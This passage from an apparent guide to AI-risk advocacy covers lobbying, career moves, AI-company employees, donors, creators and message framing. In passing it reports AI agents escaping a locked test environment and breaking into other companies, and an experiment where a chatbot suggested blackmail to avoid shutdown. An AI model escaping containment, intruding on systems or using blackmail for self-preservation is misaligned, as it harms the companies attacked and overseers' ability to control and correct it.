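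A lawmaker's comments in one meeting may not show how far they will go. Five months after Ansari raised Iran and energy use, she was among the original sponsors of the House bill to ban superintelligence, and in November she called for a ban and a pause to top the Democrats' agenda "on day 1" (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The summer's cyberattacks may have changed her mind, or she may already have been worried about superintelligence in April and used her few minutes on something else. If so, an advocate could have learned this by asking.

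The House referred that bill to the Oversight Committee, whose subcommittee had held the roundtable. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and Democrats will then be in control. An advocate who meets Ansari before then can ask her to help reintroduce the bill and to get a hearing date from the committee's new chair.

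## Requests for people with relevant skills, jobs at AI companies, money or an audience

Some listeners have something that campaigners and researchers find hard to get, such as a skill that AI safety groups struggle to hire, a job inside a company that builds advanced AI, money to give away, or an audience. They can do much more than send a letter, but the requests also require more of them, and a listener who follows poor advice may lose a salary or a visa.

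### People who could change career

Graduates who accept the case for AI risk are often told to "work on AI safety". The usual reason given is that very few people do. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, estimates that two to three thousand people work full-time to make AI go well.

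Few organisations can take a beginner, however. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. If a speaker persuaded 200 graduates to apply, and they were as strong as the usual applicants, about eleven could expect to get in. The fellowship lasts only a few months, so most of those eleven would soon be applying for something else.

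More money would not quickly create more places. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, so even groups with funding hired people who needed almost no supervision. They gave more weight to a reference from a researcher they knew than to credentials, interviews or publications. AI tools may make it harder for beginners to get hired, because junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that experienced ones notice. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. These are impressions from a small group that MATS chose. A reader who asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

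A rejection is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. *MATS fellow selection* found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave fellows, depending on the year. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Because mentors rated only people who got in, the test may still identify applicants who would have struggled. Repeat applicants did better than first-timers, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. Someone who narrowly missed a place has good reason to try again, but a person whom MATS has rejected twice at the first stage should probably look at other kinds of work.

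#### What the courses' employment figures mean

BlueDot Impact has trained more than 7,000 people and says that hundreds of them now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its courses take about 25 to 30 hours, and a quarter of graduates report finding an "impactful" role within six months, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's website.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with its founder's estimate of the size of the field. A quarter of 7,000 is 1,750 people, or more than half of everyone he thinks works full-time on making AI go well. Probably "impactful" includes jobs outside the field, such as biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, or the 25% describes only the graduates who answered a survey, though BlueDot may have trained most of the field. The 25% also leaves out people who quit partway through. If half of those who start a course finish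 it, and none of those who quit find such a role, the rate among starters is 12.5%. Some of the successful graduates would have found the same jobs without the course.

MATS's alumni survey has a similar problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that its 123 respondents chose to reply and lean heavily toward the engaged and successful. A course is still a low-risk way for listeners to find out whether they enjoy the subject, but they shouldn't resign from a job expecting a one-in-four chance of a new one.

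#### Skills outside research

People who would make poor researchers can be useful in other jobs. In Qureshi's 2026 write-up of an interview for 80,000 Hours, organisations the group had surveyed often named operations as their biggest shortage, including people to manage staff, keep accounts, find offices and hire. They also lacked people who could handle the press or write for the public, and there was still great demand in policy and government. According to the interview, it is very possible to enter such roles within a couple of months without a background in AI.

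That timing seems optimistic for policy. Teichman's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how regulations are made, which they said people mostly learn by working in government. After two months of study, a civil servant learning about AI may therefore be more employable than an AI researcher learning about government. GovAI, a research centre whose alumni went to places including the US Senate and the AI Security Institute in 2025, plans to adapt its programmes to careers outside research and policy.

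An accountant may find a post faster than a mathematician, but even a shortage of accountants may mean few vacancies, since a group of fifteen people needs only one. Some listeners can do more by staying with their current employer. A hospital regulator or bank supervisor who moves to her agency's AI team already knows the institution and keeps her pension.

A speaker should therefore replace the request to "work on AI safety" with a trial that the listener can fail without serious harm. The engineer in Berlin who secures a bank's payment systems is close to the intended audience of BlueDot Impact's technical course, which BlueDot describes as an on-ramp for engineers from industry. He could take the course in the evenings and then spend a month of weekends on a small project, preferably with a researcher who could later give him a reference. If both go well, he can apply for AI safety jobs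 while still employed at the bank. He should also decide beforehand when to stop looking, because his six months of savings would cover a gap between jobs, but an open-ended search could leave him without money or a job.

An accountant could run the equivalent test by doing one month's books for an AI safety group. The group gets some help even if she decides she prefers her current job.

### Employees of AI companies

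Someone who works at an AI company can raise a concern internally, sign a public letter, report the company to an authority, refuse particular work or resign. Resigning is irreversible, and the employee bears the consequences, not the advocates outside the industry who may find it the most impressive option. Employees can sometimes get a result without resigning.

In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. NDTV Profit reports that he dropped the gift after the group helped defeat Alex Bores in New York and many OpenAI employees objected. Staff opposition may not have been his only reason, since the group had become an embarrassment in other ways. But the employees had a specific request, and the person who could grant it worked at the same company. Persuading OpenAI to delay a profitable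 model would be harder, because the delay would cost the business and its investors money.

An employee who raises a concern alone should do it in writing, name the system and the test result, and ask who will decide and by when. A written question with a date is harder to forget than a spoken remark, and it gives the employee a record to show a lawyer if the company later punishes them.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

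On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped a locked test environment and also broken into another company, Modal Labs. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies that build frontier models. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

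The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. 6abc misreported this as a request for the slowdown itself in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Someone who tells a legislator that 1,300 signatories called for a pause will be wrong, and any signatory present could correct them.

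Signing the open letter was fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's response, which said the company hoped to contribute to such work under the government's leadership. When a company's leaders have signed, an engineer's signature is weak evidence of what the engineer would do against their wishes.

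The letter may also have been useful as evidence to governments that many people at all the main companies would accept a rule that applied to everyone. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a letter can't change that. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios's headline, in which each party gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. There is little sign yet of what the letter achieved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also began to talk of pacing AI development that month, but Axios links his change of tone to the break-in.

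Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter that year, urging their own companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it uses AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let it use Anthropic's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the work. The employees were asking their managers to give up a contract, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than those on the other letter. They also took a larger risk, which an advocate should point out before asking a listener to sign something similar.

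#### Reporting a danger and refusing work

Whether the law protects an employee who reports a danger depends on their job, what they report and whom they tell. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers staff of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The provision doesn't cover a salesperson who overhears the same facts, or a tester who takes them to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

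A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the act itself. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and under certain conditions it also protects people who go public. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule has less protection.

American federal law protects people who tell the securities regulator that a company has misled investors, but it had no similar protection for people who report AI safety concerns when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to add it in May 2025. An employee outside California should ask a lawyer whether that has changed before sending anything. The visa holder in San Francisco also needs an immigration lawyer, because even where retaliation is banned, she may have to leave the country long before she receives any compensation.

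Refusing one task is less drastic than resigning. An engineer might decline to remove a safeguard and offer to work on something else. The manager may agree, or may give the task to a colleague. If the colleague does it, the refusal has changed little, unless several people refuse together.

#### Staying or leaving

In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach as a reason to work at a leading AI company, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) told readers to be willing to leave if they concluded the work was harmful. By 2024, events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summarised its updated view as "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role, the kind of work and the company. The review draws on three surveys of people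 80,000 Hours considers experts. The 2024 revision was written well before AI agents started breaking into other companies, so it may understate both the danger and the value of having careful people inside.

An employee of an AI company can read test results that outsiders never see, and can join colleagues in the sort of pressure that preceded Brockman's change of mind. If she leaves, the company may replace her with someone who worries less about AI risk. But a high salary, unvested shares and friends at work make it harder to notice that a job has stopped doing any good. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

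Leaving can also give a person a public voice. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. He has since appeared in a widely shared video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer of a documentary that has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. But people hear about Ladish and Kokotajlo because their departures led to something. An engineer who resigns quietly and joins a games company gives up her access and at most slows her old team until it hires a replacement.

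Whether someone should stay at an AI company depends more on their job than on the employer's reputation. An engineer who makes models more capable, and who believes that more capable models could kill everyone, has a weak case for staying. A tester who can delay a release has a strong case, though it gets weaker each time managers ignore her results. She could write down now what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model after it failed a test she considers essential, and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. Otherwise, whatever happens, she can justify another year by telling herself that she can do more from the inside. An advocate can help her write that note, but someone with no visa, mortgage or shares at stake shouldn't press her to resign.

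### Donors

Leading the Future would have received the gift that Brockman dropped. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that the group wants a single national AI rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The group told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. WYSU (2026) later reported that it had raised more than $75 million by June 2026. The lower figure probably leaves out some affiliates and pledges.

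The largest known backer of its rival, Public First, is Anthropic. Anthropic gave the network's non-profit arm $40 million in two payments, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Amodei gave another $1 million himself, and several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter. Anthropic said its second payment, of $20 million, could not be used to influence any candidate's election. That condition restricts less than it appears to, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on policy advertisements and keep other donors' money for candidates.

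The two sides spent more evenly than they raised. By 20 October, Leading the Future had reported spending about $34 million on congressional races, compared with $39 million by groups that want stronger safeguards, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit later gave totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, though the second figure comes from Public First itself.

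#### What the political money bought

Leading the Future backed more winners, but its funders often gained less from those wins than the results suggest. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, has called for federal guardrails. Its campaign against Bores helped to defeat him, 39% to 35%, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

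Public First backed Bores, who lost. It may have done better with Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and won House seats, though nobody knows whether they would have won without the money. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million opposing a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It was a bad year for Republicans, so the group can't claim much credit for the Montana candidate's defeat.

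AI money may even hurt the candidates who receive it. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. After the New York primary, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had got very little for the millions they had spent across 35 elections.

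Donors who want regulation face another disadvantage. A federal law has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. A dollar that helps elect an opponent of regulation may therefore do more than one that helps elect a supporter.

#### From $100 to $1,000,000

The costs of research are clearer than those of politics, though its effect on AI risk is no easier to measure. MATS gave each fellow in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals, travel and mentors' time. BlueDot Impact (2026) announced that it had given out $50,000 in quick, small grants and wanted to triple that amount. The requests in the table are suggestions rather than the results of any study.

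| Gift | A reasonable first request | How far the money goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | Pay for something a local group needs this month | Hire of a room, or printing for a stall |
| $1,000 | Support a small-grants scheme or a local campaign with a vote coming | 2% of the grants BlueDot had announced |
| $10,000 | Ask two or three groups what they would do with it that they otherwise couldn't | A third of one MATS fellow's stipend and computing |
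| $100,000 | Help to pay for a manager or a senior researcher who can supervise others | Three MATS fellows, if mentors are available |
| $1,000,000 | Pay for independent advice, then commit money to a few groups over several years | Under 2% of what Public First spent on the elections |

Donors should also spend longer choosing where to give when the gift is larger. If careful research would make a gift 10% more effective, that improvement is worth $10 to someone giving $100, who should pick a competent group in five minutes and spend the rest of the evening writing to their representative. For someone giving $1 million, the same improvement is worth $100,000, which would justify months of work and a paid adviser with no stake in the choice.

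Large gifts can also pay for things that small ones can't. If supervisors are scarce, as Teichman's interviewees said, a donor who pays for 30 more fellows may only lengthen the queue for supervision. A promise of three years' salary might persuade an experienced researcher to leave a secure job and train others. A hundred people giving $100 each could not easily make that promise, because none of them can commit the others to giving.

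Small political donors do better to give to small campaigns than to the big networks. A $100 gift to Public First is one part in 630,000 of what it spent. The same $100 might pay for a tenth of the leaflets in a town's ballot campaign, or go directly to a candidate in a state primary whose staff will notice it. A $1 million donor has more influence, but would still have paid for only a fifteenth of the losing campaign for Bores.

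The retired donor with $20,000 a year falls between these cases. The group that persuaded him doesn't necessarily run the best projects, so he could ask each group what it stopped doing last year because it didn't work. If he is considering Public First, he should know that its opponents say regulation would favour Anthropic, and decide whether he minds funding the same side as an AI company. He could also spend a free weekday reviewing a small charity's accounts before donating to it.

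### People with an audience

AI safety groups have begun to recruit people who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship, which the Inquirer visited in Berkeley, supports about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks. At least 60% of what they publish during the fellowship must be about AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme, whose application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

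ControlAI's figures show why groups pay for this. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million, more than 200 times the total for ControlAI's channel.

Views are a weak measure of success because they don't show that anyone agreed or did anything. If one in a thousand SciShow viewers contacted a representative, that would be 1,800 people, but even if all were American, they would average only about four in each of the 435 congressional districts. The smallest campaign in the Michigan experiment on constituents' calls aimed for 22 calls per legislator. A local radio presenter with 5,000 listeners in one district could generate 25 calls there if one listener in 200 called, more than the SciShow average.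 Groups that sponsor videos could learn more by giving each video its own link to a contact form and counting how many people complete it.

#### The price of a large audience

A video's title can matter as much as its content. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk with over 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Viewers who remember only the title may think a chatbot killed someone. If they later learn it was a test, they may discount the next warning too.

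Critics also object to the money. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, though he is not neutral, having launched his own political group. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, argues more carefully that money on both sides has polarised the field. She says policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or reject, while the effects on civil rights get too little attention.

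Neither critic measures whether payment makes viewers trust a creator less. Hank Green, who did the paid SciShow post with ControlAI, says he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the other views seriously. Some viewers would conclude that his sponsor had bought his airtime. Others might trust him more because he is open about disagreeing. A researcher could test this by showing people the same video with or without a sponsorship notice, then asking them a week later what they believe and whether they trust the presenter. Until someone does, creators should name the sponsor at the start, keep control of the script, and state any doubts in the video.

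The wrong request can also lose a creator their audience. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, posts about AI mostly as it relates to work and jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, and many viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora. They might not otherwise hear from anyone in AI safety. If an advocate pushed her to suddenly switch to posting about extinction, she could lose these viewers, who are the reason to ask her. A better request is for one video in which she asks a researcher her viewers' questions.

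#### Journalists, teachers, clergy and union officers

A journalist shouldn't join a campaign that she reports on, so an advocate should instead offer documents, a source who will speak on the record, or a question that a company has avoided answering. Readers believe her because she is independent, which also means she may publish something that embarrasses the advocate.

A teacher could teach a lesson in which pupils examine the strongest arguments on each side and the evidence that would settle them. If parents complain, he can defend that lesson to his head teacher. It would be wrong to ask him to recruit his pupils, because they are children who have to listen to him, and many of them will be frightened.

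A priest or an imam speaks every week to people who mostly live near one another. If 25 members of a congregation of 200 write to the same legislator, they exceed the lowest target in Michigan. But the members won't all belong to the same party, and a cleric who appears to tell them how to vote may divide the congregation and break the rules on charities. Inviting the legislator to answer questions after a service is safer, and members can decide what to ask.

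Several unions and a conservative think tank have signed a declaration on AI policy whose priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge". A union officer can also negotiate with an employer, which most people with an audience cannot. The branch secretary whom the nurse in Leeds knows could ask members to back a demand that their hospital rehearse a day's work without its AI systems, then take the demand to the managers who can agree to it.

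## Choosing which danger to connect the request to

The branch secretary in Leeds could give her members several reasons to demand that their hospital rehearse a day without its AI systems. She could say that patients may be harmed when those systems fail, that managers may be using them to cut jobs, or that AI might one day escape human control and hospitals should practise coping without it. The harm that a message leads with is its framing. The demand would be the same under each framing, but different members might vote for it.

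Some advocates lead with extinction because it is what they most want to prevent. Others prefer to talk about jobs, children, the environment or unaccountable companies, because these are closer to most people's lives. Two recent studies support the second approach, but both tested members of the general public, and nobody seems to have compared messages on people who have just accepted the case for AI risk. An audience that has just been persuaded that AI could end humanity will probably be puzzled if the speaker then asks them to complain about a data centre's water use. The choice of danger matters more when those listeners approach colleagues and neighbours who never heard the talk.

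### A British trial of eleven arguments

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, the group that studied the Grand National protest, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the trial, recording its plan before collecting the data, so it had less freedom to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The Lab tested arguments about 11 harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction, and measured how willing people were to act. In its own summary, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the Lab ranks environmental harm first and extinction last. Job losses came well below the environment, although people mention them most often without prompting.

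A forum post about the trial gives scores as well as a ranking. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These figures are second-hand. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab gave the best argument 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The meaning also depends on what a score of zero represents. The table below uses invented percentages, and both rows fit scores of 100 and 14.

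| What zero could stand for | Willing to act after the environmental argument | Willing to act after the extinction argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is willing to act | 40% | 5.6% |
| The 36% who would act without reading any argument | 40% | 36.6% |

In the first row, the environmental argument works seven times as well as the extinction argument. In the second, showing about 29 people the environmental argument instead of the extinction argument would gain one more willing person. An advocate who cites the trial should therefore report how the arguments ranked and leave out their scores.

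The order is also less certain for arguments with similar results, which may be equally effective at prompting action. If each person read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read each argument. With groups of that size and about a quarter of people taking some action, two arguments would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

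More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a promise, but the total combines people who read different arguments, so it can't show that the environmental argument produced more signatures. Signing was also unusually easy because the participants were already answering a survey when they received the petition. In its request for research funding, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab proposed measuring harder actions too, such as joining a campaign group, and listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail outside it.

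That proposal planned experiments in both Britain and the United States. The trial had only British participants, so an American campaign that relies on it is guessing that Americans would respond the same way. They may well respond similarly to environmental concerns, given that 71% told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant.

The Lab has roots in the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its recent funders. Random assignment prevents researchers' sympathies from deciding who reads which text, but those sympathies can still affect how well each text is written, and a good text about water can persuade more readers than a mediocre one about extinction. Testing several texts for each harm, including some by people who think extinction is the best argument,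 would help separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the writing.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a strategy built from explanations, metaphors, issues and values, which were tested in survey experiments, focus groups and interviews. The danger a message names is one of the issues, and messages that name different dangers will often differ in their explanations, metaphors and values too.

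### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Participants saw a few messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling from each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Making people choose prevents them from calling everything important, which was a problem with some of the election polls. But it only ranks the 18 messages, so the top one might not lead anyone to act, and the bottom one might still be effective. People may also find a message compelling because it is well written or matches something they already believe, without being moved to do anything.

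The message people say would move them may not be the one that gets them to act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters worked with Extinction Rebellion on Facebook advertisements for local events. The advertisements reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some politely invited people and others urged them to come. People said the polite version would be more likely to move them, but the urgent one did better, so a forced choice between the two would have favoured the weaker advertisement.

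The two AI studies disagree about jobs, which ranked at the top in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. They were run in different countries and tested jobs against different arguments, and one asked what was compelling while the other asked about willingness to act. They agree about extinction, as does earlier research by the Seismic Foundation, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This support is less independent than it seems, because two of the four people who wrote up the message test work at Seismic. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four work for organisations that favour the strategy they are testing, so a sceptic ought to repeat the test.

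#### Which parts of the public might act

Seismic surveyed people in the United States and Europe in June 2025 and described five segments of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues consider two of them, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, especially receptive to everyday concerns and more likely than others to take part in civic action.

The first group is an unexpected source of campaigners against the dangers of AI. Perhaps its members follow technology news and are already politically active. In the same survey, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average about AI's negative effects, while optimism was concentrated among men and better-off people. A campaign aimed at the most worried people could therefore miss some of the people most likely to act.

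Segments help an advertiser who has to guess who will see an ad, but a speaker in a room can ask each person what they have already done.

#### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they reject the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could improve very fast sounds unrealistic. And people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which they can't do with a takeover by superintelligence.

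The reason based on death is the weakest. It comes from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against awareness of their mortality, and a large joint replication called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and which they credit with affecting opinion and policy. They explain its success by saying that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is a reason to think people need to connect a danger to something familiar, but it doesn't support the claim that talk of mass death repels them, because the film was full of it.

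They also argue that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, but for most of that time hardly anybody was trying to build one. According to the Inquirer, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Transformer describes a movement that worked mainly behind the scenes, through jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. Most people who read about the CAIS statement in 2023 were never asked to do anything about it.

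### What talk of extinction does to an audience

Some critics feared that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. A speaker who mentions extinction while asking for a child-safety law therefore probably won't make the audience care less about harm to children. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than action, so mentioning extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act.

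The way a story is told also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. People usually present extinction as a statistic about eight billion people. A speaker could instead describe one nurse in charge of a ward on the night the hospital's systems stop following anyone's instructions, as long as the audience knows she is invented. Nobody has shown that this would lead concerned people to write letters.

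Some evidence from behaviour points the other way from the message tests. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The same article describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action. After a summer of growing alarm about catastrophic risk, she joined Pull the Plug, a British protest group, and filmed its members interrupting a technology industry dinner.

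PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin during the week of the 681 sign-ups, and these would have brought in volunteers whatever Coxon said. The group also works in 17 countries, so 681 is a tiny number compared with their populations. But the message tests measure the public's average response, while the sign-ups count the few people willing to give up their weekends, whom a campaign depends on. A message about extinction could rank last with the average person and still be the best way to find those few. To check, a researcher would have to show different messages to a very large number of people and count how many who saw each one were still volunteering three months later.

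### Anger

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in Social Change Lab's trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. The Lab had expected something like this. Nine months earlier, in Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had listed five ingredients of a successful movement and put grievances first, calling anger the most obvious one.

The trial could randomly assign arguments, but not how angry people felt. People already inclined to act may also get angry easily. If so, an advocate who makes an audience angrier will gain less than the correlation suggests.

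Stefan Leach and colleagues studied 24,785 online petitions and found that posts expressing moral outrage about a petition spread more widely, but outrage did not predict how many people signed. This result and the Lab's can both be right, because the Lab looked at what people felt after reading an argument, whereas the petition study measured the language of posts. People may share an angry post because it expresses their own anger, then feel that they have dealt with the matter. Advocates who want signatures should therefore judge a post by how many signatures it brings in, because the most widely shared post may not bring in the most.

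People also need someone to be angry with. A company that hid its plans from a town is an obvious target, and a company that releases a model that failed a safety test could be one too, but a future superintelligence is not. Campaigners who talk about extinction can often describe a decision that particular people are making now, which is more accurate than talking as if no one were causing the danger.

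### The argument among advocates

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He thinks they are more likely to see extinction as a sensible worry if the speaker treats it as one, rather than sounding embarrassed and making the idea seem strange. The experiments on framing don't test this, because their participants only read a text. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers fits his claim, but nobody gave comparable lawmakers a milder briefing, so it's unclear whether speaking plainly made the difference.

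A former PauseAI worker reached a similar position after being disappointed, and has described giving up hope that people who join for other reasons will come to worry about extinction risk. This is one person's experience in one organisation, but it bears on whether new members' concerns change after they join, which the surveys don't cover.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns that a broad movement will drop the concern its founders cared about most. Leaders have to keep their members, and if most members joined over jobs or electricity bills, leaders will bargain over those issues. Nobody has tested this claim in a trial, and it would be hard to design one, so the claim rests on how earlier movements behaved and on reasoning about incentives.

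Alex McCoy and John Sherman, who want a popular campaign, reply that without everyday concerns there is no constituency to lose, and that a small group that agrees completely about extinction can't frighten a politician. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack that PauseAI condemned, suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable once a technical community had sounded the alarm without first building a coalition through which people could act politically on their anxiety and anger. The two message studies support the argument about the number of supporters, at least for mild actions like signing a petition. They provide no evidence on whether a large coalition would restrain violent people or get a useful law passed.

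The London march in February 2026 was a small coalition of this kind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, said present harms and future catastrophe "don't have to be played out against each other". About 300 people were there at the peak, compared with a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer, so joining forces may have increased turnout.

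They agreed less than Fournes made it sound. Andy, a musician on the march, wanted a licensing scheme that would allow AI only for legitimate uses. That would stop many frivolous images, but a company could still train a dangerous system for a purpose that any regulator would call legitimate, such as medical research. The coalition could march together despite this difference, but it would split if a government offered the licensing scheme and refused the pause, which is roughly the situation Leicht has in mind.

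#### How many would have to come round

The dispute depends partly on what share of people recruited through everyday harms later become willing to do something demanding about AI risk, a figure no campaign has published. Suppose an advocate approaches 1,000 strangers, and a message about everyday harms recruits 50 of them while one about extinction recruits 10. Suppose also that seven of the 10 extinction recruits are still willing to do something demanding a year later. The everyday message matches this only if seven of its 50 recruits, or 14%, are willing by then. At 5% it produces two or three such people, and at 30% it produces 15.

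These figures are invented, but campaigns could replace them with real ones. PauseAI or Pull the Plug could ask each new volunteer why they joined, then check a year later what that person is doing and which danger they now put first. The former PauseAI worker's experience suggests that few volunteers come to put the central concern first. If many did, much of Leicht's worry would go away, because the members themselves would insist on that concern.

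People who are never persuaded about AI risk can still help if what they ask for happens to reduce it.

### Dangers and requests that fit each other

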